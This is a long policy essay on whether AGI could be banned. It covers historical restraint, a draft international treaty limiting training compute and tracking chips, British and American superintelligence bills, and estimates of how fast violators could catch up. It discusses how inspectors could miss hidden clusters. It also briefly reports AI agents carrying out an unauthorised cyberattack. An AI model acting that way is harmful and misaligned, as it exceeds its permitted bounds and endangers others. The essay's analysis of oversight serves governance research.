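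States have agreed to give up chemical weapons, but some have cheated. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but international investigators concluded that its air force later used sarin and chlorine. Britain blamed Russia for a 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which Russia denied. Inspectors have handled declared weapons well but have done much worse with hidden ones. The treaty lets any member demand a surprise inspection of a suspect site, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

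### Stopping before anyone can start

Mirror life is the newest case and in one way the closest to AGI, because scientists warned about it before anyone could build it. The molecules of living organisms have a consistent handedness, and a mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of those molecules. Immune systems and predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

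In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in Science called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe. Some of the 38 had hoped to create mirror cells. The group thought the first mirror cell was at least a decade away, so their restraint has hardly been tested. Researchers have also given up little so far. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs, but chemists can produce them without a mirror organism, and the scientists did not ask anyone to stop that work.

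### Why people hold back, and which cases get counted

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people have often slowed valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics. Her examples include cloning, gene drives and much medical research. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also notes that countries have no explicit agreement against genetically modifying humans, yet they avoid it even though it might make them more competitive. She concludes from such cases that economic forces are weaker than people think.

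Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, reaches a more qualified conclusion in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). His examples range from weather weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft, and include most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Ethics and fear of catastrophe explain only a few of these cases. More often, governments thought a project too expensive or unworkable, officials fought over budgets, or a regime changed. Maas finds this mildly encouraging, because it means a technology can stall for many reasons besides a successful treaty. But a government can't count on these reasons when it wants to stop a technology. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a later version of the essay, he adds that many of the cases need further analysis and that he does not yet think restraint is warranted for AI.

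Such lists have an obvious selection problem, because restraint is easy to find where a technology had little value, and those cases are no guide to a technology that everybody wants. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) press this objection hardest in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They accept that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample" but say that a country would wait decades, perhaps centuries, for any competitive advantage from it. They argue that efforts to prevent a technology fail when the technology offers quick and overwhelming gains.

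In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded a rival kind of AI company, replies that this claim can't be falsified, because Mechanize can always say that a technology nobody developed was never decisive. One way around this problem is to ask how valuable people thought a technology was at the time. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because its officials thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders valued them more, and cheated on the treaty both countries later signed banning them. The comparison supports Mechanize's view that value matters, but it also shows that value depends partly on judgement, and rivals can judge differently.

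Maas thinks that selection mostly works the other way. People remember the weapons that states built and forget those they abandoned, so historians probably undercount restraint. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of them still unexamined. He is probably right about the undercount, but technologies that vanished without a trace were seldom ones that many people badly wanted, so finding more of them would provide little evidence about AGI. The motive is also unclear in some of the cases he lists. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to their unmanly image, but poor batteries may explain it better. Secret cheating, in contrast, makes restraint look more common than it is. A list of successful bans compiled in 1985 might well have included biological weapons, although the Soviet Union was secretly developing them.

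Close studies of individual cases help, but there are few of them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from the research group that Grace co-founded, contains only three investigated cases of people resisting a tempting technology, and neither human genetic engineering nor chemical and biological weapons is among them. One of the three is challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran a covid challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines on other evidence. Ethics boards tend to refuse because they are blamed for harm they permit and get little credit for benefits.

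AI Impacts itself gives the main reason for caution about this evidence: society would have gained enormously from faster vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have. If the companies stood to gain little, giving up faster vaccines didn't require them to resist much temptation.

### How AGI compares

Five variables seem to separate the bans that held from those that failed. The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements.

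| | Value to whoever has it | Visibility | Capable actors | Moral revulsion | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | High, but mostly years away | Low, but one funder saw most proposals | Few laboratories | Fear more than revulsion | Few |
| **Gain-of-function research** | Mostly scientific | Low, but funders see proposals | Few laboratories | Divided | Safer experiments, in part |
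| **Human cloning** | Low and slow to arrive | Low | Few laboratories | Strong | Fertility treatment |
| **Germline editing** | Uncertain | Low | Many laboratories | Strong | Embryo screening |
| **Biological weapons** | Disputed between states | Very low | Many states | Strong | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| **Chemical weapons** | Limited against prepared armies | Moderate | Many states | Strong | Conventional weapons |
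| **Mirror bacteria** | Low so far | Low | None yet | Fear more than revulsion | Mirror molecules made by chemists |
| **AGI** | Very high | High for chips, low for ideas | Few at the frontier | Mixed | Disputed |

Whether a technology is given up appears to depend most on how valuable it is. Human cloning was hard to monitor and still didn't happen, because few people had much to gain from it. Revulsion helped in every long-lasting ban, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union or Syria from pursuing banned weapons that their governments thought useful.

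AGI's value is the biggest obstacle to giving it up. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* compares it with nuclear power, which regulators restricted despite its large benefits. The pressure against restricting AI is stronger than it was for nuclear power, because a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later. Maas likewise observes that states and companies found it easier to abandon projects with a distant, uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. AI developers already earn billions from systems that fall short of AGI.

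Grace disputes the score. She argues that if superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, it is worth nothing to them, so no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it. This is right but incomplete, because developers act on what they believe, and those now racing evidently expect to survive and profit. Her argument gives advocates a reason to focus on persuading developers and governments of the danger, since changing their beliefs would change the score.

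For now, AGI development is easier to detect than any of the biological cases, but only because it depends on chips. Carlsmith counts on the concentrated supply of those chips for leverage. AI Impacts is less confident, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

Few organisations can train a frontier model today, which also favours restraint. But Maas notes that it was easier to stop a technology when a single institution controlled it, and several companies in at least two rival countries are now working towards AGI. More companies will join them if the hardware gets cheaper.

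Public feeling is harder to judge. Polls have found large majorities against building machines smarter than humans, yet hundreds of millions of people use the models that lead towards them. Maas rates public aversion to AI as weaker than in the cases where aversion helped restrain a technology. Scientists' own norms may also have less effect than they did at Asilomar. AI Impacts suggests that a taboo works best while a field is young, but many AI researchers have already committed their careers to AI.

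The dispute about substitutes is over whether people can create them. Barnett and colleagues think that nothing can compete in the long run with AI that fully replaces human workers. Drago answers that fossil fuels also had no good substitute until governments and investors paid to develop renewable energy before it was profitable. He proposes doing the same with AI that assists workers. Such AI might satisfy much of the commercial demand for AGI, but it would do less for a government that wants AGI because it fears a rival will get it first.

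Even a good record with earlier bans might not be enough, because those bans could survive some cheating. He Jiankui's experiment produced three edited children, and the anthrax release killed 66 people. AI Impacts says the danger from most past technologies grew roughly in proportion to how much of them people built, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban on AGI that worked as well as the Chemical Weapons Convention would still fail the first time someone cheated successfully, and its value would be the years of delay before then.

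## What would an enforced ban have to control?

If one successful violation can defeat a ban, the ban has to take effect before anyone builds the forbidden system. It must therefore control what developers need to build it, which today means chips, large training runs and research into better methods. The most detailed plan is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because no inspector could safely test a system against that definition, the draft limits training and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. It would also stop development short of AGI that can automate AI research, because such AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence.

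### A council of two

The treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without both, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Other powerful states could join later. The council would act only when all its members agreed, and any member could veto the decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and coordinates inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

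Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates treaty membership. One proposal is to copy an arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its facilities under a separate agreement that includes the United States.

### Limits on training

| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
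|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Developers submit their code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and need written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body makes an exception for a safe use such as medicine or self-driving cars |
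| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling on the compute used to train a model. They would rather limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas inspectors can estimate the compute in advance. They set the ceiling low because nobody knows where the danger begins, and to leave a margin for algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the ceiling allows, so developers could not legally train a successor on the same scale. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below existing levels, since it forced the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of warships.

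By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so no treaty could stop people from using them. The separate limit on further training would at least stop people from making large changes to them.

People could also go on using existing versions of services such as ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues allowed this because the models available in August 2025 did not seem able to do much of the work of building superintelligence. That judgement is harder to defend now that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI can do much of the research, a ban must control how people run models as well as how they train them, and that such controls would be more invasive. A treaty signed now would probably need these controls.

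### Finding the chips

Limits on training are hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must stay in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. The H100 is an AI processor made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Running efficiently, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At that rate they need about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup>. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the lower threshold without being detected, but would find it impractical to reach the ceiling.

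Developers could get around the rule by splitting a large cluster into many small ones. To prevent this, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by a fast connection or are used together on a task.

Governments would have 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The authorities would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity consumption, compulsory reporting and interviews with people who build data centres.

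The chance of finding a hidden data centre depends heavily on its size. Scher and colleagues think that one with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16 is well below the size they are confident anyone can detect. They chose it because a looser limit would leave people enough unmonitored chips to train dangerous models.

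The paper argues for tracking old chips as well as new ones. Tracking only new chips would be simpler, and they will soon outnumber the old ones, but the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. The paper also argues that voluntary declarations would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some chips.

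New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, which would give inspectors more factories to monitor.

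The rules are stricter for chipmaking machines than for chips. AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a country could join the treaty, build factories and then leave with the ability to make chips for many years. Every transfer of these machines between members would therefore need the council's unanimous approval.

A harsher treaty would destroy the chips. A country that decided to break it might need a decade or more to rebuild its industry, which would give others plenty of time to respond. With the chips still in place, it could move much faster. The proposal by Scher and colleagues keeps the chips because people benefit from them and because governments are more likely to accept a treaty that allows them. It therefore depends on inspectors noticing a violation early and other countries acting on the warning.

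### What inspectors can check today

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to work out what the chips are doing, in particular whether they are training a new model or running a finished one, which is called inference. The notes roughly describe the methods available in late 2025.

| Method | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Power use, physical footprint and sales records | Where large data centres are | Usable now, but weak against small clusters |
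| Inspectors and cameras on site | Whether declared chips are present, and whether they are switched off | Usable now, at a high cost in staff |
| Slow cables between chips | That the chips can run models but not carry out large training runs | Usable with the training methods of 2025 |
| Repeating a sample of declared computations | Whether the owner reported the work truthfully | Proposed, in a field that is still young |
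| Tamper-resistant controls inside chips | What the chips are doing, without an inspector present | Research, with strong versions two to five years away |
| Monitoring what people do with a running model | Whether it is helping with forbidden research | Companies already look for misuse, but nobody knows how much they miss |

The monitoring methods that work now mostly require people on site. The IAEA already runs a comparable operation for nuclear material, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Connecting chips with slow cables would be a cheap addition. It would hinder training more than inference, because training requires chips to exchange far more data, but this restriction would stop working if researchers learned to train large models over slow connections.

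Controls inside chips would make inspections less intrusive, but current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners cheat. In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that secure controls would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues found no significant progress a year later, so they count the two to five years from 2025. Factories would then need more time to produce the new chips, though Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could modify existing ones in a year or two. Until strong controls exist, the draft requires owners to accept permanent inspectors or switch their chips off.

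All these methods apply to declared sites, and a government that wanted to cheat would use a secret or military one. The draft offers less intrusive inspections for sensitive facilities, because armed forces and intelligence agencies would otherwise refuse to take part. That makes the treaty easier to sign, but inspectors would have the least access where a state could most easily hide a project.

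To deal with secret sites, the draft relies on challenge inspections, which give inspectors access to a suspect location within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 a year. The provision is modelled on the surprise inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which any member can demand. But every challenge inspection under the draft needs the council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could apparently block one on its own territory. Both countries would still have their own intelligence services, and the draft gives them all the information that the technical body collects. Either could also treat a refusal as evidence of cheating.

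### Limits on research

Algorithmic progress would undermine a ban that controlled only chips. Scher and colleagues worry about steady improvement and, even more, about a sudden advance that gives inspectors no time to adapt. They also worry about a different approach to AI that hardly needs specialised chips. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but can't see how a ban would work without them.

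The draft would restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models and into more efficient AI chips. It would also restrict work on training across scattered computers, which could make both the limit on clusters and the use of slow cables ineffective. The technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

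One precedent is American law, which since 1946 has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. Courts have not settled whether this violates freedom of speech. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have decided the question, but the government dropped it.

American and Chinese officials would check that nobody is doing forbidden research by interviewing people who used to work in the field or now work close to it. The interviewee's own government could sit in to prevent abuse. The officials would also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories.

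Monitoring researchers is feasible only if there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviews could probably reveal a large project, because it would have to recruit from the leading companies' researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers, working on a new kind of AI, would be much harder to find.

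Whistleblowers might expose what inspectors miss, particularly if people inside a secret project are afraid of superintelligence. The draft treaty would forbid retaliation against them and their families, cancel any non-disclosure agreement that prevented them from reporting, and offer them asylum. But an engineer in a closed military facility would first have to get a message out, and a government already breaking the treaty would have little reason to respect these protections.

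### Enforcing the agreement and ending it

Countries that joined could keep and buy AI chips under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, which would give countries a reason to join. A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could disrupt a project themselves, which would risk war.

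The proposed treaty has no fixed end date. The proposal suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment research has succeeded for years and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. It also calls for strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to continue development. Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, according to the proposal, but it calls for a treaty that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

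It is unclear who would decide that the conditions had been met. The council needs unanimity for any change, so one member could presumably keep the ban in force even if the other wanted to lift it. The second country would then have to obey rules it thought unnecessary or withdraw.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would open some paths to authoritarian rule, deprive people of useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They think these harms are worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could agree with every technical point in the draft and still reject it. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

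### Keeping tools and giving up AGI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes to prevent both AGI and superintelligence, mainly through controls on hardware, while people continue to develop what he calls tool AI. He objects to systems that combine high capability, high autonomy and great generality. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, can far surpass any human at that task without being autonomous or general.

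Aguirre's reasons go beyond the fear that AGI would escape control. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that safeguards can stop a model from helping to make a bomb but can't stop companies from using it to replace their workers or concentrate power. Those are permitted uses, so the harms would occur even if the AGI were perfectly obedient. Aguirre also doubts that anyone could win the race to AGI safely, because a winner would have to stop everyone else from catching up, and rivals who saw this coming would have strong reasons to attack first.

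Both plans rely on the difficulty of making advanced chips, and both would preserve AI built for particular purposes. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research to address algorithmic progress, which hardware controls alone would leave unchecked. Developers can make a tool AI more autonomous by connecting it to other software and letting it act without supervision, and it may still run on the same chips. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the system as well as count the hardware.

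### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. The term covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the human authorities. In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft, those authorities are the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police.

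Prosecutors would be too late if they acted only after a system had overpowered the army, so the draft also controls three kinds of "precursor". The first is resources, above all computing power. The government could require major suppliers to record who uses their chips and for what, and every supplier would have to report suspected violations.

The draft also lists four skills as signs of approaching superintelligence: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering training data. If a model improved materially in one of them anyway, a court would presume that its developer had run a substantial risk of building superintelligence. To convict the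 developer of recklessness, the court would also have to find that a reasonable person would have acted differently.

The remaining precursor is research that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names automated AI research and prohibits it outright. In such research, AI shapes the goals or methods without a human approving each important stage in advance. Frontier companies already use AI to speed up their own research, so this clause could affect them well before anyone came close to superintelligence.

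A government minister would set the detailed rules. Individuals could go to prison for life for offences involving superintelligence or automated AI research. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would order the destruction of the models and hardware involved. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. The ban would also apply to the government's own projects.

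The bill has little chance of becoming law, because bills that individual MPs introduce without government support very rarely pass. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but his government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were open to narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*), but it is unclear whether that debate took place.

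### The American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold the department would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not yet public. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deployment.

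The threshold is ten times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The end of the pause depends on officials setting up a department and writing its rules, whereas the end of the treaty depends on scientists solving the alignment problem. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by rushing the rules, and slow recruitment could prolong it even if the alignment problem were solved.

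Sanders and Casar have described the superintelligence their bill would ban in two ways. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The release that accompanied the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency to Ban Artificial*, describes systems that exceed humans across most domains. Both versions also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity. The difference matters because a ban on AI that matches humans would include AGI, and might also include systems that fall short of it.

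Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill is meant to ban. The objection has some force, because the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks, and OpenAI's agents had carried out such an attack in July. Supporters could reply that this is why they want the law, but companies would need to know which existing products it made illegal.

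The department would enforce both the ban and the pause. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison or a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026) quotes endorsements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees whom the bill would put out of work.

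Neither chamber has passed the bill. Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. His prospects have improved since the Democrats won the November elections, but they still have too few seats to pass the bill on their own. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives them 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. Wiblin thinks that narrower measures, such as better protection for model weights, could win support from both parties much sooner.

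ControlAI has also written a US bill, which it was showing to congressional offices of both parties in September. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explains the idea in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, where he describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. The bill would prohibit developing such systems but let companies continue with other AI for defence and commerce, so it would not impose the general pause that Sanders wants.

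Miotti accepts that none of these laws could stop a developer in another country. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, published by Mynet, quotes him as saying that only international agreements can. The British and American bills would both require their governments to seek a worldwide ban. That ban would need an inspection system much like the one Scher and colleagues have drafted.

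## How long could a ban hold as AI becomes cheaper to build?

An inspection system has to find every cluster of chips big enough to be dangerous, and the minimum dangerous size keeps falling because algorithmic progress reduces the compute that developers need. Cheaper chips also lower the price of that compute. A cluster too small to matter when a ban begins could be big enough to break the ban some years later. Some people fear that a ban would need more and more surveillance, and whether they are right depends largely on how many years that takes.

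### The catch-up calculation

Suppose a ban halts the leading developers, and one violator carries on with a fraction *f* of the compute they used. Each year, better methods divide the compute needed for any given capability by *g*. To match the halted frontier, the violator's methods must become 1/*f* times as efficient, which takes

*t* = log(1/*f*) / log(*g*) years.

The most common value of *g* comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score had halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. At that rate, a violator with 10% of the frontier's compute would catch up in 2.2 years, and one with 1% in 4.4 years. Carlsmith uses the same estimate and gets nearly the same results.

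If the frontier developers had trained on 100,000 H100s, a violator with 1% of that computing power would need 1,000. According to the MIRI treaty paper, it becomes uncertain at about that size whether intelligence services could find a hidden data centre.

How long a ban holds depends on the logarithm of *f*, so hunting for chips brings diminishing returns. Cutting the violator's compute from 1% to 0.1% of the frontier's adds only 2.2 years. With the violator still at 1%, slowing research so that compute needs halve every 16 months instead of every eight adds 4.4 years.

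The formula gives the time needed to reach the halted frontier, which may be well short of AGI. Suppose AGI would have taken 100 times the frontier's compute with the methods available when the ban began. A violator with 1% of the frontier's compute would then need a 10,000-fold improvement, which takes 8.9 years at the same rate. Nobody knows the real gap between the frontier and AGI, but it shrinks the longer governments wait to impose the ban.

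### How fast do compute needs fall?

Newer estimates of *g* are mostly higher, and all are very uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family shared a training recipe and differed only in scale, so their differences in capability showed the effect of compute alone. They attributed the rest of the frontier's improvement to better methods, and concluded that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year.

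That figure depends heavily on only 12 Llama models. One family gives a rate of about 4x a year and another about 20x, and the full range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first-named author of the MIRI treaty, measures something closer to what a violator would do. Using models released between 2023 and 2025, Scher estimated how quickly the smallest amount of compute needed to reach each level of capability was falling. The median across the levels was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was nearly 60x. His overall guess is 20x, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 200x.

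Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows what is possible and can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. A ban could not remove this advantage, because the weights of many strong models are already public. But distillation helps only until the follower matches the best model available to learn from. A violator might therefore progress at a rate such as 20x a year until it reached the frontier where the ban had halted development, and more slowly after that.

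Scher's method is also sensitive to a few unusual models, and the rates for individual levels of capability range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. One critic suspected that two inefficient models had skewed the result. When Scher removed them and got 16x and 44x, the critic withdrew that objection but still thought the rates too high, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and to use extra computation when answering. But both agreed that 3x a year, roughly the 2024 estimate, was too low an estimate for catching up.

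*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviews all these estimates. Its author, who worked on some of them, guesses 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Recalculating the 2024 estimate with newer data widened its range to between 1.5x and 64x. The 2024 study also assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

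The table applies the formula to each estimate. The ranges in brackets are the original ones, and they are not strictly comparable because the researchers calculated them differently.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain *g* | Years to catch up with 10% of the compute | Years to catch up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 2.2 (1.4 to 3.9) | 4.4 (2.8 to 7.8) |
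| Llama families and combined benchmarks | 6 (1 to 50) | 1.3 (0.6 to never) | 2.6 (1.2 to never) |
| Epoch newsletter's guess | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 (0.6 to 3.3) | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| Scher's guess for catching up | 20 (2 to 200) | 0.8 (0.4 to 3.3) | 1.5 (0.9 to 6.6) |

On the central estimates, a violator with 1% of the compute would take one and a half to four and a half years to match the most advanced AI from before the halt. All of these rates come from a period when companies were free to do research and spent more on it every year.

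### How far could the requirement fall?

In arguing against an indefinite pause, Barnett used the human brain to suggest that the compute needed for AI could fall very far. He started from Carlsmith's estimate that the brain's computing power is around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second. A person's first 30 years last about a billion seconds, so a brain performs roughly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP while growing up and learning a profession. Barnett inferred that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about that much compute, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The MIRI treaty's ceiling is also 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

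He thought the cost could fall further, because the brain did not evolve to be cheap to manufacture. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban raised the cost of making chips by 1,000%, he argued, a decade of ordinary hardware progress might cancel the increase. For algorithmic progress, he relied on a study that found the compute needed for computer vision halved about every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives that study's 80% range as an efficiency gain of 1.8x to 6x a year.

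The brain estimate is very rough. In the 2020 report that Barnett used, Carlsmith treated anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second as plausible, and he did not rule out much higher figures. Over 30 years, that range gives 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the lowest figure is right, people could train human-level AI with too little compute to need permission under the treaty. The highest figure is 100 times the treaty's ceiling. The calculation also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before the child began to learn.

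Dozens of models had already passed that ceiling by mid-2025, and none of them was AGI. The brain is some evidence that far more efficient methods are possible, but it doesn't indicate when anyone will find them. Barnett's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a compute limit could last indefinitely, but it does little to show that one would fail within ten years.

He is more definite about hardware. If algorithms stopped improving but chips went on getting cheaper at the historical rate, a violator who could afford 1% of the frontier's compute at the start could afford all of it after 13 to 20 years. This assumes that the violator can buy the new chips, which a ban would try to prevent.

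### Would a ban slow the progress that undermines it?

Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause if fewer people work on capabilities and they have less compute for experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support. The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements raised efficiency less than twofold, and everything they tested raised it only 7.9-fold when combined.

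They then trained models of several sizes, using both the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew as they used more compute. Extending that trend to the scale of 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,360x. Nearly all of it came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales. At a very small scale, 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain over the period might have been only 20x, which is less than chips improved over a decade.

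If that pattern holds, a cap on compute also slows research into algorithms. A method that works well only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment, so researchers who can't run large ones may never learn that it works. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute could "substantially slow" algorithmic progress for this reason.

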